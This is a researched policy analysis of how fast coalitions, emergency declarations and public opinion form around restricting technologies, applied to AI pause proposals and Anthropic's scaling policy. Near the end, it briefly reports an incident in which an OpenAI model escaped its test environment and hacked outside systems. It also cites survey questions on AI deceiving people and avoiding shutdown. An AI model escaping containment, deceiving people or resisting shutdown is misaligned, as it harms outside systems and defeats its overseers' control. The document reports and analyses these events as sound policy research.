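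The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), outside experts appointed by WHO, found many reasons for the delay. Data were poor, and some national authorities at first denied the extent of the outbreak. Warnings from experienced staff either did not reach WHO's leaders or did not register with them. The leaders also worried about challenging governments and damaging the economies of poor countries. Critics had already attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over the H1N1 flu. The economic worry was justified, because more than 40 countries later imposed travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended.

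The panel also criticized the trigger for giving WHO no option between a full emergency and no declaration. It suggested an intermediate level that would alert other countries earlier and be easier to declare.

WHO was faster with COVID-19. Its committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and WHO recorded "divergent views" among the members. The director-general declared an emergency on January 30. An independent panel later concluded that he could have done so on January 22, but that the eight days might have made no difference given how little countries did, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* reports that the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". The declaration led mostly to advice, which governments were free to ignore.

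WHO acted quickly in 2026. A laboratory in the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus, on May 15, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa. The director-general declared an emergency within two days. He told reporters it was the first time a director-general had done so before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026), in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, think earlier Ebola epidemics gave WHO strong reasons to act early. That same month, WHO declined to declare an emergency over a deadly hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, so it was not declaring emergencies indiscriminately. Despite WHO's quick response, the Ebola virus had probably been spreading for weeks before anyone identified it, and there were almost 600 suspected cases by May 20.

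Officials seem to avoid repeating the mistake they were last blamed for. After critics said WHO had overreacted to flu, it was slow to act, and it moved faster only after waiting had proved harmful in an Ebola epidemic. These are very few cases, but they suggest a risk for AI. If an agency halted a training run and the model turned out to be harmless, the agency could wait longer before halting another.

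### When one holdout is enough

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear test explosions, but it enters into force only when all 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. By September 2026 the treaty had 179 parties. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine of the 44 were not among them: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Egypt and Israel.

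Each country's refusal to ratify also gives the other countries a reason to refuse. The US Senate voted against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Supporters of the treaty built much of its machinery anyway. A preparatory commission set up a worldwide monitoring system that can detect nuclear explosions. Countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty is not the only reason for this, but a good deal of restraint seems possible even when a ban has never been in force. That restraint is fragile, and in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

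If an AI treaty could take effect only after every country with a leading developer had joined, each of those countries would have the same veto. If it could take effect without one of them, that veto would disappear, but the others might be unwilling to be bound. Majority voting solved this problem for refugees in 2022, but no country then risked losing a technological race by agreeing.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

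One of the clearest AI examples is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a specified level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If it could not introduce them in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI.

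Anthropic did act on part of this policy in May 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) writes that it has taken such precautions when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that these safeguards came at a reasonable cost. It had already loosened one trigger in October 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that a model's ability to act autonomously at a certain level has since led to further evaluation rather than automatically to a higher safety standard.

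On February 24, 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It gave these reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
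- **Governments had moved slowly.** The political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to comply.** The policy's highest levels might require security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND considers "currently not possible".

In its policy document, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Like Congress in 1987, Anthropic changed the rule before the most demanding part applied.

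Anthropic still has two conditional promises to delay models that could at least double the pace of AI progress. If it is clearly ahead of all its competitors, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise would apply in a close race with even one careless competitor.

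Anthropic also still judges its own risk assessments. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether an assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks. Outside reviewers can publish criticism, but the policy gives them no veto. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. The board can amend the policy after consulting the trust, and by the end of May the company had revised it three more times, according to its list of versions.

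Critics replied that the company had broken its word. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with being tied to a mast. One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky on the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them to a mast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless, and asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic cannot.

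Anthropic's point about competitors is reasonable, and Russia made a similar complaint about the test ban. But the company had expected part of the difficulty from the start. In 2023 it thought that one company might be unable to put the later safeguards in place alone, and it hoped that by the time they were needed, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. In 2026 it described winning that help as "a long-term project" and "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable".

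## How long do coalitions for restricting a technology take to form?

Campaigns to restrict a technology have taken from two years to more than three decades to win a lasting rule, and some never won one. The final decision usually came much faster, sometimes within days. Political scientists explain this pattern in three main ways, which differ over what has to happen during the long early stage.

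### Three accounts of how policy changes

John Kingdon studied how issues reach the US federal government's agenda in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three "streams" that flow largely independently. In one, officials come to see something as a problem. In another, specialists work out proposals. In the third, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when the three come together.

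Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift to a new problem suddenly, while a workable proposal for major change takes far longer to develop. Specialists have to revise it until it looks technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to the public and elected officials. Attention often moves on before anyone could develop a proposal from scratch, so most opportunities for major change pass unused. Successful advocates have a proposal ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to.

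Kingdon's account therefore implies years of preparation for an opportunity that may be brief, but it doesn't specify how long either lasts. It is also easy to apply after the fact. Reviews cited in Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* found 645 journal articles that applied the framework between 2000 and 2022, and the great majority of such studies are case studies. Critics have complained that many of them tell stories instead of testing hypotheses. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg think the better recent work has answered this criticism, but accept that some scholars still use the framework carelessly.

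Paul Sabatier's theory focuses more on who is pushing for change. An *advocacy coalition* is a group of officials, companies, researchers, journalists and campaigners who share core beliefs about an issue and coordinate their efforts. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these core beliefs from deeper values, which apply to every issue, and from views about particular policy instruments. According to *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012), the theory predicts that people will change their minds about instruments before they admit a weakness in their core beliefs. It also predicts that the line-up of allies and opponents in a major controversy will stay fairly stable for about a decade. The evidence is mixed, since some studies have found members defecting.

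Sabatier's *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) recommends that researchers study policymaking over a decade or more, partly so that they can see how a policy turned out. This period is not a finding about how long coalitions take to form.

According to the theory, a shock such as an accident or a change of government can make major change possible, as can new learning or a negotiated agreement, but none of these is sufficient. A coalition also has to exploit the opening, which takes resources such as legal authority, public support, information, money and skilled leaders. Opponents are most likely to negotiate when both sides find the current situation unacceptable and have no other venue where they can pursue their goals.

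Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why policy can barely move for years and then change abruptly. Governments can pay close attention to only a few issues at once, so they leave most of them to small communities of specialists. When a single interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call this a "policy monopoly" in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. A policy monopoly depends on a favorable public image. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had one while people associated it with economic progress and expertise, but the monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage.

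Political change can reinforce itself once an issue draws attention beyond specialists. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. A single large event or a slow accumulation of small ones may cause such a burst. A large event may also change little. Grossman points out in *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* that nuclear accidents and energy price shocks have affected nuclear policy differently even in neighboring countries.

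In all three theories, visible change happens quickly but follows slow work. The theories differ on whether that work is mainly writing a proposal, building an alliance or changing how people see the technology. None includes an estimate of how long the work takes, so any estimate has to come from cases with known dates.

### Six campaigns

In February 1954, fallout from Bravo, a huge US nuclear test in the Pacific, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how growing concern about fallout produced an influential worldwide protest movement. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955, though largely as propaganda, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). President Eisenhower endorsed the idea in 1957, and the United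 States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing and began formal talks in 1958.

Talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over inspections. American military leaders and weapons scientists feared that the Soviets would cheat, while the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and in 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

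The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both superpowers eager to reduce tension. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban that excluded underground tests and so needed no inspections. Negotiators agreed on the text in 10 days, and the three governments signed it on August 5, nine years and five months after Bravo. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts more than eight years of negotiations, which must include the exchanges before formal talks began.

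Kingdon's theory fits this ending well. The United States had suggested a limited ban as early as 1959, four years before political conditions favored it. President Kennedy still needed the support of his military, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave grudgingly in return for an aggressive program of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. By ending the most visible tests, the treaty also reduced public pressure for a complete ban, which negotiators did not finish until 1996.

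International limits on ozone-depleting chemicals took longer to achieve. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985, countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, the Montreal Protocol set the first international limits, requiring industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

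Governments then tightened the limits quickly. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. The protocol made this easier by letting its members adjust the limits on chemicals already listed without ratifying a new treaty each time. That feature would suit a compute cap, which would also need frequent revision.

Biologists restricted their own work much sooner. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists appear to have complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research,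 issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines were conditions for receiving federal money and did not bind private companies. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none.

The campaign against landmines began in October 1992, when six charities and advocacy groups formed a coalition. Formal arms control talks required consensus and produced only weak restrictions. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban on antipersonnel mines outside those talks and sign it by the end of 1997. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, five members that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they would leave.

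The US nuclear freeze campaign grew faster than any of these but failed to win a freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 the movement drew as many as a million people to a rally in New York. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze that October. President Reagan opposed a freeze and won 49 states in the 1984 election. The campaign may have pushed him toward later arms control agreements, though historians disagree about how much.

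Germany's parliament voted to leave nuclear power 111 days after the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, but the vote followed decades of opposition to nuclear power. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in February 1975, and the Green Party, which grew partly out of such protests, joined the national government in 1998. That government agreed on an exit with the power companies in 2000 and put it into law in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition postponed the exit only months before the Fukushima accident on March 11, 2011. The government took its oldest reactors offline within days of the accident, and on June 30 parliament largely returned to the earlier plan, voting to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

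| Campaign | Starting event | Main decision | Time between them | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' letter, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 1 year 11 months | 16 months after Asilomar |
| Landmines | Joint campaign, October 1992 | Treaty, December 1997 | 5 years 2 months | 14 months after Canada's invitation |
| Nuclear tests | Bravo, February 1954 | Limited treaty, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months | 10 days to agree on the text |
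| Ozone | Scientific warning, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years 3 months | 28 months after the report of Antarctic ozone loss |
| German nuclear exit | Wyhl occupation, February 1975 | First exit law, 2002; second vote, June 2011 | 27 years; 36 years | 111 days after Fukushima |
| US nuclear freeze | Forsberg's proposal, 1980 | None | – | – |

These times depend on the choice of starting events, which is debatable. When the report on Antarctica came out, governments already had a framework treaty, a decade of research and some national bans to build on, so counting 28 months from that report makes ozone protection look too much like a fast response to a shock. Germany's 111 days are even more misleading because they leave out the preceding 36 years. The sample also overrepresents successes, as the sample of emergency measures did.

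### What made the fast campaigns fast

The recombinant DNA rules needed the agreement of very few people. Most of the relevant researchers knew one another's work, many depended on one funder, and hardly any biotechnology companies existed to object. The researchers were also giving up little, since they expected to resume once they had suitable precautions. The test ban also needed few parties to agree, since three governments could settle the text among themselves, although France and China ignored it and tested in the atmosphere.

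Substitutes made several restrictions easier to accept. The nuclear powers could move their tests underground. Armies could use other weapons instead of landmines, which earned their makers little money. Chemical companies could develop replacements for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had long resisted regulation, but in 1986 it supported international limits, which would also apply to its foreign competitors and help create a market for the replacements.

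Governments may also have to pay for industry's acceptance. German power companies consented to the nuclear phase-out of 2000 but sued over the faster one of 2011, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

Leaving out the most reluctant countries sped up the landmine treaty. Their absence was acceptable because a country that gives up mines benefits even if others keep theirs, mainly because fewer civilians are maimed on its own soil. The nuclear freeze campaign could not leave out a reluctant superpower, since it wanted both to stop together. It drew crowds and had votes in the House, but it lacked the president's support, and the military opposed it.

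Germany's existing anti-nuclear movement seems to best explain why it decided so quickly to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima. Neighboring France witnessed the same disaster and kept its reactors. In terms of Sabatier's theory, the German coalition already had the beliefs, a party and a law, and the shock removed the remaining resistance.

### The AI coalition up to mid-July 2026

Researchers had written about losing control of advanced AI for well over a decade before it became the subject of a public campaign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in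 July.

That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accepted a description of the problem but endorsed no remedy, so in Kingdon's terms, the problem had advanced much further than the proposals.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 10, 2026) that progress was slow partly because the technology still looked mundane to anyone who judged it by what it could do at the time, so most policymakers saw no need to act. He adds that even willing legislators would have struggled to write good rules before the dangers had taken shape. Anthropic therefore backed laws that mostly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California and New York adopted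 such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. A more demanding California bill was vetoed in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went much further than disclosure. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. This reverses the usual order of a conditional restriction, since the ban would apply first and end when the conditions were met. The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden.

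People with views that different can sign the same statement without forming a coalition in Sabatier's sense, which requires shared core beliefs and coordinated work. A signer who fears human extinction and one who mainly distrusts technology companies could easily disagree about what evidence would justify lifting the ban.

The most prominent support from inside the industry came in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, warned that AI systems might become able to design and train their own successors, which it called *recursive self-improvement*. As evidence, it reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems in May. It concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone in February, but it now expected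 to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

Like the nuclear freeze, this proposal requires rivals to stop together. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause would need a trigger, a rule for lifting it and someone to judge both, but does not specify them. It notes that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and writes, "We don't have that long." It promised research and discussions with policymakers and other companies. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to raise the subject with lawmakers in the following months.

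Amodei's essay, six days later, asked for something more ordinary and more fully developed. He wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological weapons;
- loss of human control;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic published a legislative proposal at the same time. Amodei thought stronger measures might become necessary fairly soon, but did not want to write them yet.

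He also called the moment "a unique window of opportunity". Evidence of danger had become hard to dismiss after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. The public was turning against unregulated AI, and policymakers were unusually open to new ideas. If he was right, Kingdon's theory suggests that Congress would be more likely to require tests before release than to adopt a pause, because a draft law existed only for the tests. Governments had made a similar choice on the nuclear test ban, when they adopted the limited version that was ready and the full ban was delayed for decades.

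Supporters of restrictions also disagreed about who should decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* described Anthropic's proposal alongside a report OpenAI had published a day earlier. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. The two positions are compatible, since a government could order the coordinated pause that Anthropic describes, but OpenAI did not commit to supporting one in its report. Employees of several leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, went further in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July.

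Amodei wants democracies to share advanced chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and gradually bring other countries into the group. A larger lead over China could give American companies more room to slow down. But Anthropic's conditions for a pause require developers in several countries to stop and be checked. China may see little reason to cooperate with countries that are trying to keep it behind.

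### The coalition against restrictions

The opposing side is also an alliance of groups with different aims. Its best-known members include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the social media company Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and much of the Trump administration. Brockman's role shows that one company can have people on both sides. Many developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, oppose licensing and release rules they could not easily meet. Some researchers doubt that the systems people fear will arrive soon.

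They argue that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China, whose government would use AI for military power and repression. Anthropic accepts much of this, and had cited less careful competitors when it dropped its own promise to pause. The argument is stronger against a pause by one country than against a restriction that takes effect only if China stops too, but opponents can reply that nobody could be sure China had stopped. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the scale of AI infrastructure complicates any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown.

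The economic argument against restrictions is that delay also does harm. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Vice President JD Vance warned an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Opponents add that differing laws in 50 states would burden small companies most. Amodei partly agrees about the benefits of speed, since he wants faster approval for drugs that AI helps discover. A short pause triggered by specific evidence would give up fewer of these benefits than a permanent ban, but developers might not believe the pause would be short.

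Other critics, including the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, worry about power. Willison (2026) quotes Howard, who would rather open up self-improving AI to as many people as possible than slow it down. Howard argued that a leading laboratory that really wanted a slowdown should stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else have access to it. Otherwise, he thought, a company could keep advancing while it restricted its competitors.

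Anthropic's motives were easy to question because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in China, pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for the sale only days before its statement. The article exaggerated Anthropic's request, which was for the option to pause, not an immediate pause. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* also expected critics to accuse the company of protecting its dominance or marketing through fear. It said Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

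The opponents had much more campaign money. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to separate funds it set up for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Amodei also promised substantial money for Anthropic's new proposals.

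Spending did not always decide the outcome. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. In December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Baumgartner and Jones's theory helps explain why both sides cared so much about the states' power to regulate. A campaign that fails in Congress can still succeed in a state, as the campaigns for disclosure laws did, so removing that power would close the main route that had worked. By June 2026 the administration had shifted its position slightly, and Amodei welcomed a new executive order that gave the federal government a somewhat larger role.

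### How AI compares with the earlier campaigns

In mid-July 2026, the public campaign for AI restrictions was three years and four months old. The landmine campaign reached that age eight months before Canada's invitation and less than two years before its treaty. The test ban movement reached it in the summer of 1957, the year Eisenhower endorsed the idea and six years before a treaty. Ozone campaigners were then about to win an American ban on most CFC spray cans, but international limits were a decade away. By these precedents, the AI coalition was not unusually slow, and a national law on testing was a more realistic near-term goal than an agreement among rival countries.

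AI shares some features with the faster cases. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and one of them, Anthropic, had offered to stop under certain conditions. Existing models would be a partial substitute during a pause, since customers could keep using them. But the companies have no equivalent of underground nuclear testing, which let states keep developing weapons under the 1963 test ban, and their investors are paying for the next model. Anthropic's offer also depended on competitors that had not made the same promise.

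The protest movement is the least certain part of the comparison with Germany's nuclear phase-out. Germans who had marched against nuclear power for decades wanted the reactors closed, which is what parliament did. Much of the public anger at AI in 2026 was about jobs and data centers, and Amodei thought the hostility to data centers was largely an outlet for wider economic fears. After a shock, people with those concerns might back a halt to frontier training, but they might prefer wage insurance or a local ban on new data centers.

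## How quickly does public support form, and how long does it last?

Many Americans became worried about AI within about eight months in 2023 and have stayed worried since. Reactions to a single event usually fade faster. After two mass shootings and the Fukushima accident, most of the shift in American opinion reversed within four to twelve months.

Public support for a measure can change separately from how much people care about it and how well they understand it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The question did not describe the switch, which could mean control over access to chips, a way to withdraw a model from its users or a way to cut the power to a data center. Each would need different laws. The 86 percent figure also doesn't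 show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

Public understanding of AI is patchy. In a survey of 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under half could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately judge its ability to avoid being shut down. Respondents who knew more were more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop very advanced AI, so better information would not necessarily reduce support for restrictions.

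### What earlier research found

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay, "Up and Down with Ecology". At first, only specialists and interest groups worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is also confident that society can fix the problem. People gradually learn what sacrifices a solution would require, often from them, and lose interest as they become discouraged or bored. Public attention then moves to another issue. Interest in the first problem may revive now and then, and the agencies and programs that governments created when interest was high often survive.

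Downs argued from examples such as pollution, poverty and race relations, and did not measure how long each stage lasts. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that most people do not suffer from directly, whose causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and that no longer make exciting news. The dangers of frontier AI fit the first two conditions fairly well but the third poorly, because new models and incidents keep making news.

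In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland used news coverage and congressional testimony to study focusing events, including hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Larger disasters generally drew more attention, but the effect on policy depended heavily on who was organized to use that attention. Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on an oil spill liability law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed one 17 months later. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief because few organized groups advocated preventing damage.

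After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, well-organized opponents of nuclear power saw the accident as proof of danger, while well-organized supporters pointed out that the safety systems had kept people from serious harm. An AI developer could make the supporters' argument about any incident that caused little damage.

Christopher Wlezien's "The Public as Thermostat" (1995) deals with demand for policy. When pollsters ask whether the government should do more, the answer depends partly on how much it is already doing:

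R = P* − P

The public's demand for more of a policy depends on how much it wants and how much it already has. Wlezien compared US budgets from the 1970s to the early 1990s with survey answers on whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. When defense spending rose, fewer people then wanted it to rise further. He found a similar pattern for a group of social programs.

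If AI policy works the same way, a modest law could reduce demand for a stronger one, as the limited nuclear test ban seems to have done. Without a law, demand would probably not fall. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of American adults who said the government does not regulate AI enough rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. Federal rules changed little in that time, so the increase, if it is more than sampling error, probably means people wanted more regulation than before.

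Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's "Effects of Public Opinion on Policy" (1983) examined 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy changed significantly, and checked what the government had done by a year later. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43 percent of cases, in the opposite direction in 22 percent and not at all in 33 percent. The rest were unclear. Policy followed opinion more often when the change was large and lasting and the issue was salient.

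These figures may slightly overstate how responsive policy is to public opinion, since pollsters tend to ask about policies that politicians are already debating. They also describe what happens after opinion *changes*. A large majority that has stayed the same size for three years gives legislators no new reason to act this year rather than next.

### How opinion moved after four disasters

Pollsters sometimes ask the same question before a disaster, soon after it and again later. CBS News and the Pew Research Center did this for nuclear power, and Gallup did it for gun laws.

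| Event | Share who | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Approved of building more nuclear plants (CBS News) | 69% (1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986, after Chernobyl) |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Favored more use of nuclear power (Pew) | 47% (October 2010) | 39% (March 2011) | 44% (March 2012) |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | Wanted stricter laws on gun sales (Gallup) | 43% (October 2011) | 58% (December 2012) | 49% (October 2013) |
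| Uvalde school shooting, May 2022 | Wanted stricter laws on gun sales (Gallup) | 52% (October 2021) | 66% (June 2022) | 57% (October 2022) |

Opinion moved quickly after the Sandy Hook shooting. In a Gallup poll completed eight days later, support for stricter gun laws was 15 points higher than in the previous poll. About 60 percent of that increase had disappeared ten months later. A similar share of the shift in opinion had disappeared four months after Uvalde and a year after Fukushima. Each poll has a sampling error of three or four points, so these rates are rough, but opinion moved back toward its earlier level in all three cases. The results of another Gallup question fit this pattern. In early March 2011, days before Fukushima, 57 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy, and the same share did a year later.

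After Three Mile Island, by contrast, approval of new nuclear plants did not recover, and it fell further after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Some of the initial drop may have come before the accident, since the earlier poll was from 1977. Chernobyl, rising construction costs and an active protest movement may all have kept opinion from returning to its old level. A shock may therefore have a lasting effect when later events seem to confirm its lesson.

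A policy can have high public support even when few people consider the issue a top concern. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In March 2018, the month after the high school shooting in Parkland, Florida, 13 percent named guns, then a record, and 67 percent wanted stricter laws on gun sales. By the autumn, the share naming guns was back in the low single digits, while 61 percent still wanted stricter laws.

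Congress responded differently to the school shootings at Sandy Hook and Uvalde. In early 2013, soon after Sandy Hook, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but in April a bill to extend the checks won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. In 2022, President Biden signed a gun law 32 days after the Uvalde shooting. The law was much more modest than universal background checks, which probably explains why it passed so quickly.

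### How opinion on AI has changed

Pew has repeatedly asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38 percent were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52 percent by early August 2023 and was 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

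That increase may have lasted because people were reacting to a technology they kept encountering at work, at school and in the news, rather than to a single disaster. Some negative views have since become more common. Pew Research Center found that the share expecting AI to lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

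Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center published its results in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked the question three times. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported results from AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute.

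| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| YouGov | July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The last two polls came after July 21, when the public learned that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The best comparison is between YouGov's poll at the start of June and its poll of 1,559 adult citizens at the end of July, four to six days after the disclosure. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly went from 65 to 63 percent, well within the sampling error of about three points, so the incident had not noticeably changed how many people held this view by then.

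This comparison should exclude the 71 percent from early May. The three answers to that poll's question add up to 100 percent, so YouGov probably didn't let people say they were unsure. Comparing that figure with the July poll would wrongly suggest that worry fell by eight points after the incident.

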